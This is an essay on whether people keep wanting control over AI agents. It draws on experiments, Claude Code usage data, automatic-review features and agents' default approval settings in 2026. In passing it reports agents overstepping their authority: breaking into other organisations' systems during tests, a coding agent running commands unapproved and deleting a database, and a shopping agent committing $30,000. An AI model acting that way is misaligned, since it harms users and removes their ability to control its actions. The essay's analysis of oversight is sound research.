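In Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), participants imagined managing flood protection for a city and decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, they forecast the water level, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Every centimetre of error cost them money. Some participants were told that the adviser was an algorithm and others that it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same forecasts. The researchers made the adviser's first forecast so wrong that anyone who followed it lost 30 per cent of their starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good.

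The researchers found that the algorithm lost no more influence than the expert after the first round, although it should have lost more if people judge algorithms more harshly than humans. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight participants gave to advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after accounting for what they had expected of their adviser at the start. These differences are large compared with the average weight of 0.36.

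However, this estimate compares only two rounds for 76 people, and the 0.28 could plausibly be due to chance. The study was also too small to rule out a sizeable extra penalty for the algorithm straight after its mistake. Participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods beside each forecast, which made it easier to dismiss one terrible forecast as an exception, and few people see such a record when an agent makes a mistake like deleting the wrong file.

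These participants had the final say throughout. They learned to defer more to an algorithm that was performing well, as a sensible person would. Nobody asked whether they would have been willing to give up the final say.

### What other people do

Other users' choices also influence whether people use an algorithm. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, Judek (2023) asked 254 online participants to forecast a share price themselves or use an algorithm's forecasts instead. Half read that few earlier participants had used the algorithm, and 52 per cent of them chose it. The other half read that most had used it, and 65 per cent chose it. Both descriptions were true, because Judek had split a pilot survey of 29 people into two halves, and 36 per cent had used the algorithm in one half and 71 per cent in the other. Since every participant read one of the two descriptions,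 the experiment can't show whether popularity attracted people or unpopularity deterred them.

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. The paper's own experiment suggests a reason. Participants in Britain imagined being a new consultant whose report, prepared with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, had disappointed a client. They reported more regret if the consultant had gone against what others at the firm usually did. They also reported more regret after using AI than after using the analyst, but the gap was smaller where AI was the usual choice. Once AI use is common, a disappointed user no longer has to explain why she did something unusual.

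Resistance to AI could therefore fade in a workplace without anyone learning that the AI is accurate. It could also return without the AI making new mistakes, if respected colleagues went back to doing the work themselves. But both experiments concern whether people use an algorithm, so neither shows that people want less control over one because their colleagues use it. The consultants' choices and regrets were also hypothetical.

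### Approving less and interrupting more

Evidence from everyday use comes mainly from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions.

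Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

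The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press account of the same research, says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The figures can be read either way, because interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without one. The data can't show whether users were watching during those turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

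The reasons for interrupting say more about what users wanted. These are the commonest in a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
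| The user changed what she was asking for | 5% |

Claude sorted the reasons for interrupting, so the categories are approximate. The largest group fits the first two motives for adjusting a forecast, correcting errors and adding knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Both motives should weaken as agents improve. Interruptions by people who wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds should decline more slowly, but they make up only about an eighth of the total.

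Figures for Anthropic's own staff fit the prediction that people exercise less control as performance improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Outside the company, among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because some actions were wrongly classified as involving a human. Even users who would prefer to approve each step can't practically do so when a task has hundreds of steps.

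### Forty taps on "yes"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests that Claude Code sends them. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests, because nearly all the actions may have been harmless.

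A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers to work on a coding project, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people might take more care with their own files. Tiredness explains only part of the failure, since most testers did not refuse the command even near the start.

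The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some difference is natural, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command. But people who had lost interest in control would presumably approve the plans as well. Users seem to have tired of approving small steps whose importance they can't easily judge, while still caring about what the agent sets out to do.

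By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had already, at some point, either switched off permission checks or told it not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Unlike the surveys, these figures show users' preferences through their choices. Users could control each step at no extra charge, but many accepted some risk to avoid doing so.

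Companies have since replaced many of these requests with automatic checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A similar mode was the default in the code editor Cursor by June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the editor's documentation. Anthropic made its own version the default for individual and small-team plans from 14 August, and later announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

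People who approved each action only to prevent accidents should welcome the automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study, far more than the testers did. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant confirmation makes people careless, but points out that the check would still have let 11 per cent through. The check offers less to people who wanted to make the decisions themselves, however few mistakes it makes.

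Anthropic and Cursor expect some people to keep approving actions by hand. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the automatic check as a convenience that can be too lenient or too strict, and tells anyone who wants strict control to approve actions personally.

### Did anyone change their mind?

All these figures come from companies' data on their own users, and the companies sell more when agents can work for longer. The comparison by experience is also between light and heavy users, who may have differed from the start. Anthropic included only people who joined after 19 September 2025 and published in mid-February, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions. Most people who disliked handing work to an agent would have dropped out long before that.

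Selection of this kind could explain the whole rise in automatic approval. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic similarly suggests that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became shorter after mid-January partly because its user base had doubled and become more varied. Heavy users also work differently from others. According to data from Cursor, 81 per cent of heavy users used subagents (helpers that the main agent directs) on one day in June 2026, compared with 15 per cent of users in the middle band.

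Default settings also make the rise harder to interpret. New users of Claude Code started with manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along. Since August the default has favoured automatic checks, so people who use them may not have chosen to. At Cursor, a pre-ticked box in the approval window could change a user's settings for all later work. The reply to *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on the company's forum, concedes that the box wasn't clear enough about consent. The share of users who deliberately return to manual approval would now be more informative than the share who use automatic checks.

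Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* gives some evidence that people trust AI with important work, rather than handing over only easy tasks and wanting control back for the rest. Researchers at Stanford used the company's tools to analyse Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People also directed the work in almost three-quarters of the conversations, with Claude helping, and they tended to change its output before using it. The research is a snapshot, so it can't show what those people had delegated first, and someone who asks for legal advice still makes the decision themselves.

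Coding, however, makes it relatively easy to give up control, because a programmer can run the software to see whether it works and can often undo a change that doesn't. Anthropic expects the shift away from approval to be slower, or to take another form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A customer choosing a pension plan, for example, has no quick way to test it.

There is fairly strong evidence that people tire of approving routine steps, but much weaker evidence that experience makes them stop wanting control. If people switch off permission requests mainly because of fatigue, they might still welcome a form of control that takes less effort. The rejected plans suggest one such form, in which the user decides the direction and then leaves the agent to carry it out.

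### After agents overstepped their permissions

In mid-2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents had gone far beyond what anyone had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. Learning of these incidents was a real-world counterpart to seeing the admissions model make mistakes. If visible failures renew the wish for control, the disclosures should have led users to go back to approving more actions themselves.

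Anthropic's latest dated figures on users' settings are from June, too early to show a response to what emerged in July. In August, the company moved away from asking users for approval by making automatic checks the default. In the announcement, the company justified the change by citing the test results and users' habit of clicking through requests, and didn't connect it with the incidents. The new default is poor evidence of what customers wanted, because the company chose it. Some alarmed customers might have preferred a better automatic check to more requests, especially if they suspected they would have clicked "yes" to the dangerous action too.

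Most users also only read about these incidents. The 2015 participants had watched the model make repeated errors on a task they understood, which may put people off more than news of somebody else's agent. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, is a closer parallel. It describes an agent that began running commands without approval, one of which deleted a database. The user then restored manual approval at least ten times because the setting kept changing back. But this person had always approved commands by hand, so the accident confirmed a preference they already had rather than reviving one they had lost.

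A company could test the second prediction by tracking the same users' settings each week through the summer of 2026 and comparing people whose own agent had done damage with those who had only seen the news. Pew's June 2025 survey of the wider public predates the incidents, so asking its question again would show whether more people now want control over how AI is used in their lives.

In the flood experiment, participants relied more on the algorithm as good forecasts followed the bad one, which gives some reason to expect that any return to manual approval will be brief. But following that bad forecast cost them about 60 pence. Someone who has lost a database may need more than nine good results before she lets an agent work unsupervised again.

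## What kind of control would a competitive market supply?

A user who has stopped approving her agent's actions can start again only if the company that sells the agent still offers that option. Offering control may attract customers who would refuse a product they can't adjust, but the company has to pay to build and support it, and customers may use it to make the product perform worse.

### When adjustment pays in accuracy

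Suppose an electricity company offers a forecasting algorithm to all its planners, and each planner decides whether to use it or rely on her own judgement. The company wants the lowest average error across all of them, including those who refuse the algorithm. Let h be the average error of unaided planners, m the error of the locked algorithm, and a the error of the algorithm after its users have adjusted it. Let L be the share of planners who would use the locked version and A the share who would use the adjustable one. The average errors across all planners are then:

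locked version: L × m + (1 − L) × h = h − L(h − m)

adjustable version: A × a + (1 − A) × h = h − A(h − a)

The adjustable version gives lower error when A(h − a) > L(h − m). Each side is the share of people who use a version multiplied by the accuracy they gain from it. Letting people adjust an algorithm usually raises the share and often lowers the gain, so the result depends on which changes by the larger proportion.

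The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide figures for a worked example. The uptake figures come from their second study. The errors, measured in percentiles, come from the last round of their third study, where people who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5.

| Version on offer | Uptake | Average error of its users | Average error of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 47% | 18.2 | 21.5 |
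| Adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Freely adjustable | 71% (assumed) | 20.25 | 21.5 |

When people can adjust the model freely, one and a half times as many use it as when it is locked, but each gains about a third less from it, so the overall error hardly changes. When adjustments are limited to 10 percentiles, more people use the model with no loss of accuracy. The locked model would do as well only if about 74 per cent of people used it.

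These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. They combine two experiments, and the error figures come from the one in which people picked their own method. They also depend on a guess that free and limited adjustment would attract equally many users, which is reasonable because people in the third study chose the two about equally often.

Suppose the model is perfect (m is 0), but users still move its forecasts by 5.04 percentiles on average, as they did under the 10-percentile limit, so their error is 5.04. At the old rates of uptake, the adjustable version still has a lower overall error, 10.7 against 13.0, because so many people refuse the locked one. But the locked version now does better once its uptake passes about 56 per cent, compared with 74 per cent before. A 5-percentile change will often improve a forecast when the model is off by 18 percentiles, but any change to a perfect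 forecast makes it worse.

If the model were perfect, more people would probably use it without being able to adjust it, which favours the locked version. But people who could adjust it might learn to leave it alone, which favours the adjustable version. If everybody were willing to use either version, the locked one would be more accurate by however much error people's adjustments added.

A tighter limit works better in this example. With a limit of 2 percentiles, 68 per cent of people used the model and moved its forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. If people did the same with a perfect model, the overall error would be 8.7 percentiles, two lower than with the 10-percentile limit. An employer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to give employees less control as its algorithm improves, but to leave them a little as long as some would refuse a version they couldn't adjust.

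### How little control is enough to sell

A software company earns nothing from people who don't buy its product, so it cares more about how many of them there are than about the errors they make. In the second study, letting people adjust the algorithm's output by up to 2 percentiles attracted 21 more users per 100 people, and raising the limit to 10 attracted only 3 more. If each user pays $10 a month, the 2-percentile limit brings in an extra $210 a month per 100 potential customers, and the wider limit adds at most about $30 to that. A company that would have to spend more than the added $30 to offer the wider limit should stop at 2 percentiles.

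If buyers barely notice how much control they get, sellers gain by offering little. The control may be real, since the user's change alters the forecast, but the algorithm still determines nearly all of the result. The advice that Dietvorst and colleagues give managers has a similar effect. They warn that employees who must use an imperfect algorithm unchanged may become dissatisfied or press for a change, and recommend letting them adjust it by a limited amount. This is sensible for a company that wants better forecasts, but it is also a way to get people to accept an algorithm that makes nearly all of the decision.

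Buyers may look more closely at how much control they get when more is at stake. Participants in that study could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents for forecasting the test scores of students they would never meet. Few people would as readily accept an algorithm that let them move their surgery by ten minutes but not refuse it. A rival could also advertise the wider control that the first company left out.

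Even a control that people rarely use can prevent a very large error. *AI "agents" can do your shopping*, from CBS News, reports that Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a technology start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. A rule that the agent must ask before committing more than $500 would have stopped this, and might have interrupted him only a few times a year.

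A spending limit gives people less control over choices within the budget. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add insurance without exceeding the limit. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms that the seller offered and the agent accepted, and pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

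Sellers may also have a reason to withhold control over particular choices. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher point out in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that the software company Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". Mastercard reports that its shopping assistant turns 15 to 20 per cent more browsers into buyers than ordinary search does. A retailer that profits when its agent adds travel insurance would lose money by asking the customer first. It could give her plenty of control over colours and delivery times, where her choice costs it nothing, but very little over the extras.

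### Whose preference reaches the seller

A person who buys an agent for her own use chooses it, pays for it and lives with the results. If she dislikes how much it does without asking, she can change a setting or cancel her subscription. She has less influence when a shop provides the agent, as Amazon and Walmart do with their assistants. She may pay nothing for it, and the shop can recover the cost through her purchases, so the shop has reason to please her mainly when that leads to sales.

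At work, the buyer is usually the employer. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used central settings to make automatic checks the default for all 550 employees, instead of having each of them approve actions. An administrator can also switch the automatic checks off for a whole organisation, so an employer could require more human approval than its staff want. Either way, the seller receives a single decision from the employer rather than one from each person who uses the agent.

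Employers can have good reasons to reduce approvals. Anthropic reports that among businesses that adopted automatic checks, the people using them complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). That figure may overstate the checks' effect, because the most active programmers may have been the first to switch them on. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the checks because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were tempted to turn all protection off. The company wanted more safeguards than its engineers did, and the checks were a compromise.

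Control can also belong to another employee. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that employees build for their colleagues. By default, a person must approve any action that changes something, but the employee who built the agent can alter that rule. A colleague who uses the agent may therefore work under an approval rule she did not choose, even though she may have to explain the agent's mistake to a client.

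Employees can still influence these choices by complaining, leaving or quietly working around the software. This matters less to an employer that can easily replace them, and AI that does more of their work makes them easier to replace.

The timing of Anthropic's change suggests that large buyers matter more than individual ones, since the customers with the largest contracts got the longest notice. Automatic checks became the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026. Large organisations stayed on manual approval unless they opted in, which gave their administrators time to review the change, and in October Anthropic promised to email them before switching their default. Individuals who had already chosen a setting kept it, so nobody lost the option of manual approval.

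Like the bank customer who wants less AI in loan decisions, a job applicant rejected by a hiring program did not buy the software. Her wish for a human decision can influence the seller only through the employer or the law.

Companies can do much more about AI that they did not buy. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that major retailers have blocked shopping agents from their sites. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while trying to steer shoppers to its own agent. Amazon could do this because Muse needed access to its site. A job applicant has no similar way to block an employer's software.

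### Why competition may favour agents that don't ask

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep pushing people out of decisions. He compares "tool" AI, which gives information and leaves people to approve and carry out any action, with "agent" AI, which acts by itself. A navigation app is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Some writers had proposed building only tools because they seemed safer. Gwern thinks this would be unstable, since people who used agents would outcompete those who didn't.

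His economic argument starts with the time people take. Suppose an agent works on a task for 50 minutes and spends another 10 waiting for a person's approvals. Removing the approvals shortens the job by a sixth. If a later agent does the same work in 5 minutes, the approvals still take 10, and removing them shortens the job by two-thirds. The person is no slower, but waiting for her now takes up a much larger share of the job. Anthropic makes the same point to customers in *Running auto mode in production*, where it says human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel.

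Accuracy can change in the same direction. Gwern describes how "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help, developed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the computer and chose between the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People's main remaining contribution was preparing the opening moves.

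Gwern also thinks people want results more than advice. For example, they want to get somewhere without driving, and good directions are only a substitute. He concludes that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and because building them makes business sense.

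His other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can learn by choosing what to look at, which experiments to run and how much effort to spend on each problem. This bears less directly on customers' control, because an agent could learn by acting freely in a test environment and still ask before it spends a customer's money. The economic argument is the more serious threat to approval, because asking for approval takes time however the agent was trained.

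Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole economies and describe a process that could make oversight less useful as well as more expensive. Companies and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in human skill at it. A company that stops training junior accountants because AI will soon do their work will eventually have fewer senior accountants who can tell when the AI is wrong. The company may then find, correctly, that its employees' approvals add little.

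The argument is weaker while people can still improve on the AI. If technical progress stalled while experienced people could still catch important mistakes, a company might lose money by removing those people. Gwern also accepts that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects that the pressure will remain.

Competition also acts more strongly on companies than on households. A trading company that waits for a person to approve each order may lose every profitable trade to a faster rival. A woman who spends ten minutes choosing a hotel loses only ten minutes. She may want speed when she competes with other buyers for concert tickets or a flat. Otherwise she can keep choosing her own hotels as long as she thinks it is worth the time, even if the hotel, the booking site and the airline have all automated their side of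 the transaction.

### What people may go on wanting to decide

Gwern is right that many people would like to reach their destination without driving, but others take the coastal road because they enjoy the drive. Lasting demand for control is most likely where taking part in the decision is partly what people want, or where nobody else can contribute what they do.

Taste is the clearest case. An agent can find every winter coat in a customer's size and price range, but she may not know which one she likes until she sees them together. She needs to choose from a few good options, but doesn't need to approve each search that produced them. An agent could therefore do nearly all the work and still leave her the decision she cares about.

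Predicting her taste more accurately might not replace that choice. Bartholomew and Becher describe a study in which people booking a trip learned that their choices could be predicted, then deliberately picked options that did not match their stated preferences. The two professors interpret this as a way of reasserting independence. If the reaction is common, an agent that predicts a customer's taste perfectly could still annoy her by deciding for her. But those people reacted to being told about the prediction, so a company could avoid the problem by not mentioning it.

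A person also has reason to keep control when she has information her agent lacks. This reason should last longest for things she has chosen not to tell the agent or has only just decided.

Responsibility can also make people want the final say, and how strongly they want it depends partly on contracts. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the American retailer changed its terms in March 2026. If a customer authorises the Gemini agent to act for her, Target treats the agent's purchases as authorised by her and makes her responsible for reviewing them. She can still return the goods. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* adds that several large banks have warned customers that they may have to pay when an agent misunderstands them. A customer who bears the cost of an agent's mistakes has a good reason to check its purchases.

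A guarantee weakens that reason. American Express, for example, has said it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. But money can't transfer every kind of responsibility. An accountant who signs a client's tax return is still responsible for it, and someone whose agent sends a cruel message to her sister will still have to apologise. People in these positions may want to read the agent's draft first, even if it almost never contains a mistake.

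Finally, people value some activities for their own sake. Bartholomew and Becher mention the pleasure of anticipation in shopping and suggest that the things people choose help shape who they are. Chess is an even clearer example. Computers have long played better than any person, and people now contribute almost nothing to advanced chess, but they still play each other because letting a computer choose their moves would defeat the purpose of playing.

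This kind of demand doesn't depend on people being better than AI, so better AI should not remove it. But meeting it gives people control over only a small part of what affects them. Someone who cooks for pleasure decides what happens in her kitchen but has no say in how an algorithm stocks the supermarket. A lasting taste for doing things oneself is compatible with the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which human creators survive mainly in niche markets or as high-level directors of work done by AI.

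### What agents asked for in 2026

I would expect sellers to ask users for fewer approvals as their agents improve if competition pushes people out of decisions. But if people's reasons for wanting control last, sellers should keep asking about payments, personal messages and matters of taste, even after they stop asking about routine steps. The default settings of agents sold in 2026 give some evidence on both predictions.

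Claude Code asked the user before every command and file change until automatic checks became its default in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has a looser default. It can work freely inside a project folder but must ask before it leaves the folder or uses the internet, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked before many actions, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026). Shopping agents asked about every payment, as techAU's *Grok Bot can now go shopping with your money* reports for xAI's agent and Financial Express reports for ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay with a user's card.

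| Agent | When a person had to approve by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | Before every command and every change to a file |
| Claude Code, from 14 August, individuals and small teams | When the automatic check kept blocking Claude, or Claude asked for the go-ahead |
| Codex, June | Before changing files outside the project folder or using the internet |
| Kiro, November | Before many actions that the user had not allowed in advance |
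| OpenAI's workspace agents | Before any action that changes something |
| Grok Bot, September | Before every payment |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November | Before every purchase |

The coding agents fit the competition argument fairly well. Gupta reports in *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said he couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts. Users of other products also wanted relief from the prompts. One wrote to Kiro's developers, "I am really tired of approving every single request." The developers found that users approved 97.1 per cent of requests, close to the figure for Claude Code, and that 13.4 per cent of sessions began with all approvals switched off.

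In November, Kiro added its own automatic check. During a week of trials inside Amazon, users' existing rules settled about 70 per cent of actions. The check reviewed the rest and referred about 2 per cent of those to a person, so it raised questions about fewer than 1 per cent of all actions. In ordinary use before the change, 15.8 per cent of actions had led to a question. The two figures come from different groups of users, but the difference is very large.

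But sellers have not all adopted the same default. Kiro's check is off unless the user turns it on. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide, still recommended for most tasks the mode that asks the user for approval, and users of the desktop app had to enable automatic review in the settings before they could select it. Competition had not forced these companies to remove human approval by the end of 2026. However, OpenAI's recommended mode let the agent edit files and run routine commands in its folder without asking, so the remaining difference was mostly in what should happen when the agent needed to act outside that folder.

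The companies also left similar decisions to the user. She sets the task and the boundaries, the agent works within them, and it notifies her when something falls outside. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a similar set of choices for connected apps. A user can have ChatGPT ask every time, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically. This could be the minimal control that a seller would offer inattentive buyers, but a careful buyer could equally choose it, since she keeps the decisions that matter and avoids the ones she would approve anyway.

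Anthropic has some evidence that users lose little safety from the change. Among sessions that its systems flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the comparison may reflect differences between the people or their work, and an AI model rated the harm. The comparison also counts only accidents, so it leaves out users who would have liked to choose a different design for their program.

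Prices offer a clue about whether users of coding tools want more control or less. None of the three companies describes an extra charge for approving actions by hand. Kiro charges the user's plan for each action it sends to the automatic check, and OpenAI says its version can add to usage. Anthropic charged for the small amount of extra computing until it made the check the default. Users who paid extra were therefore paying to be asked less often, not for more control. But the charges cover the cost of running the checks and may be a poor measure of how much users value them.

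Demand for control looks more likely to last in shopping. A ChatGPT Wallet customer sees the items and the total, then approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. Grok Bot also receives a card number that works for only one payment. This caution matches consumers' views. In a Visa survey cited by KSL, 23 per cent of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. Even the founder of Tasklet, the company whose agent found the $30,000 speaking slot, told CBS News that he likes to control where his money goes and doesn't recommend agents for shopping yet.

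His "yet" makes the evidence hard to interpret. People who want approval steps because agents are unreliable or vulnerable to fraud should stop wanting them when those problems shrink, as programmers did with routine commands. techAU presents Grok Bot's approvals as a safeguard while users gain trust, and OpenAI plans to let customers set spending limits and approve some kinds of purchase in advance. An Amazon tool already buys a product without further approval when its price falls to a level the customer has set. DoorDash and Uber say agents place few orders so far, so sellers may be designing for cautious early users.

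OpenAI's planned limits could help separate the two explanations. Once customers can approve purchases in advance, those who only feared a costly mistake should raise their limits as the agent proves reliable, and let it buy their coats as well as their printer paper. Those who enjoy choosing, or who want their clothes to be their own choice, should let the agent buy printer paper but continue to choose their coats themselves.
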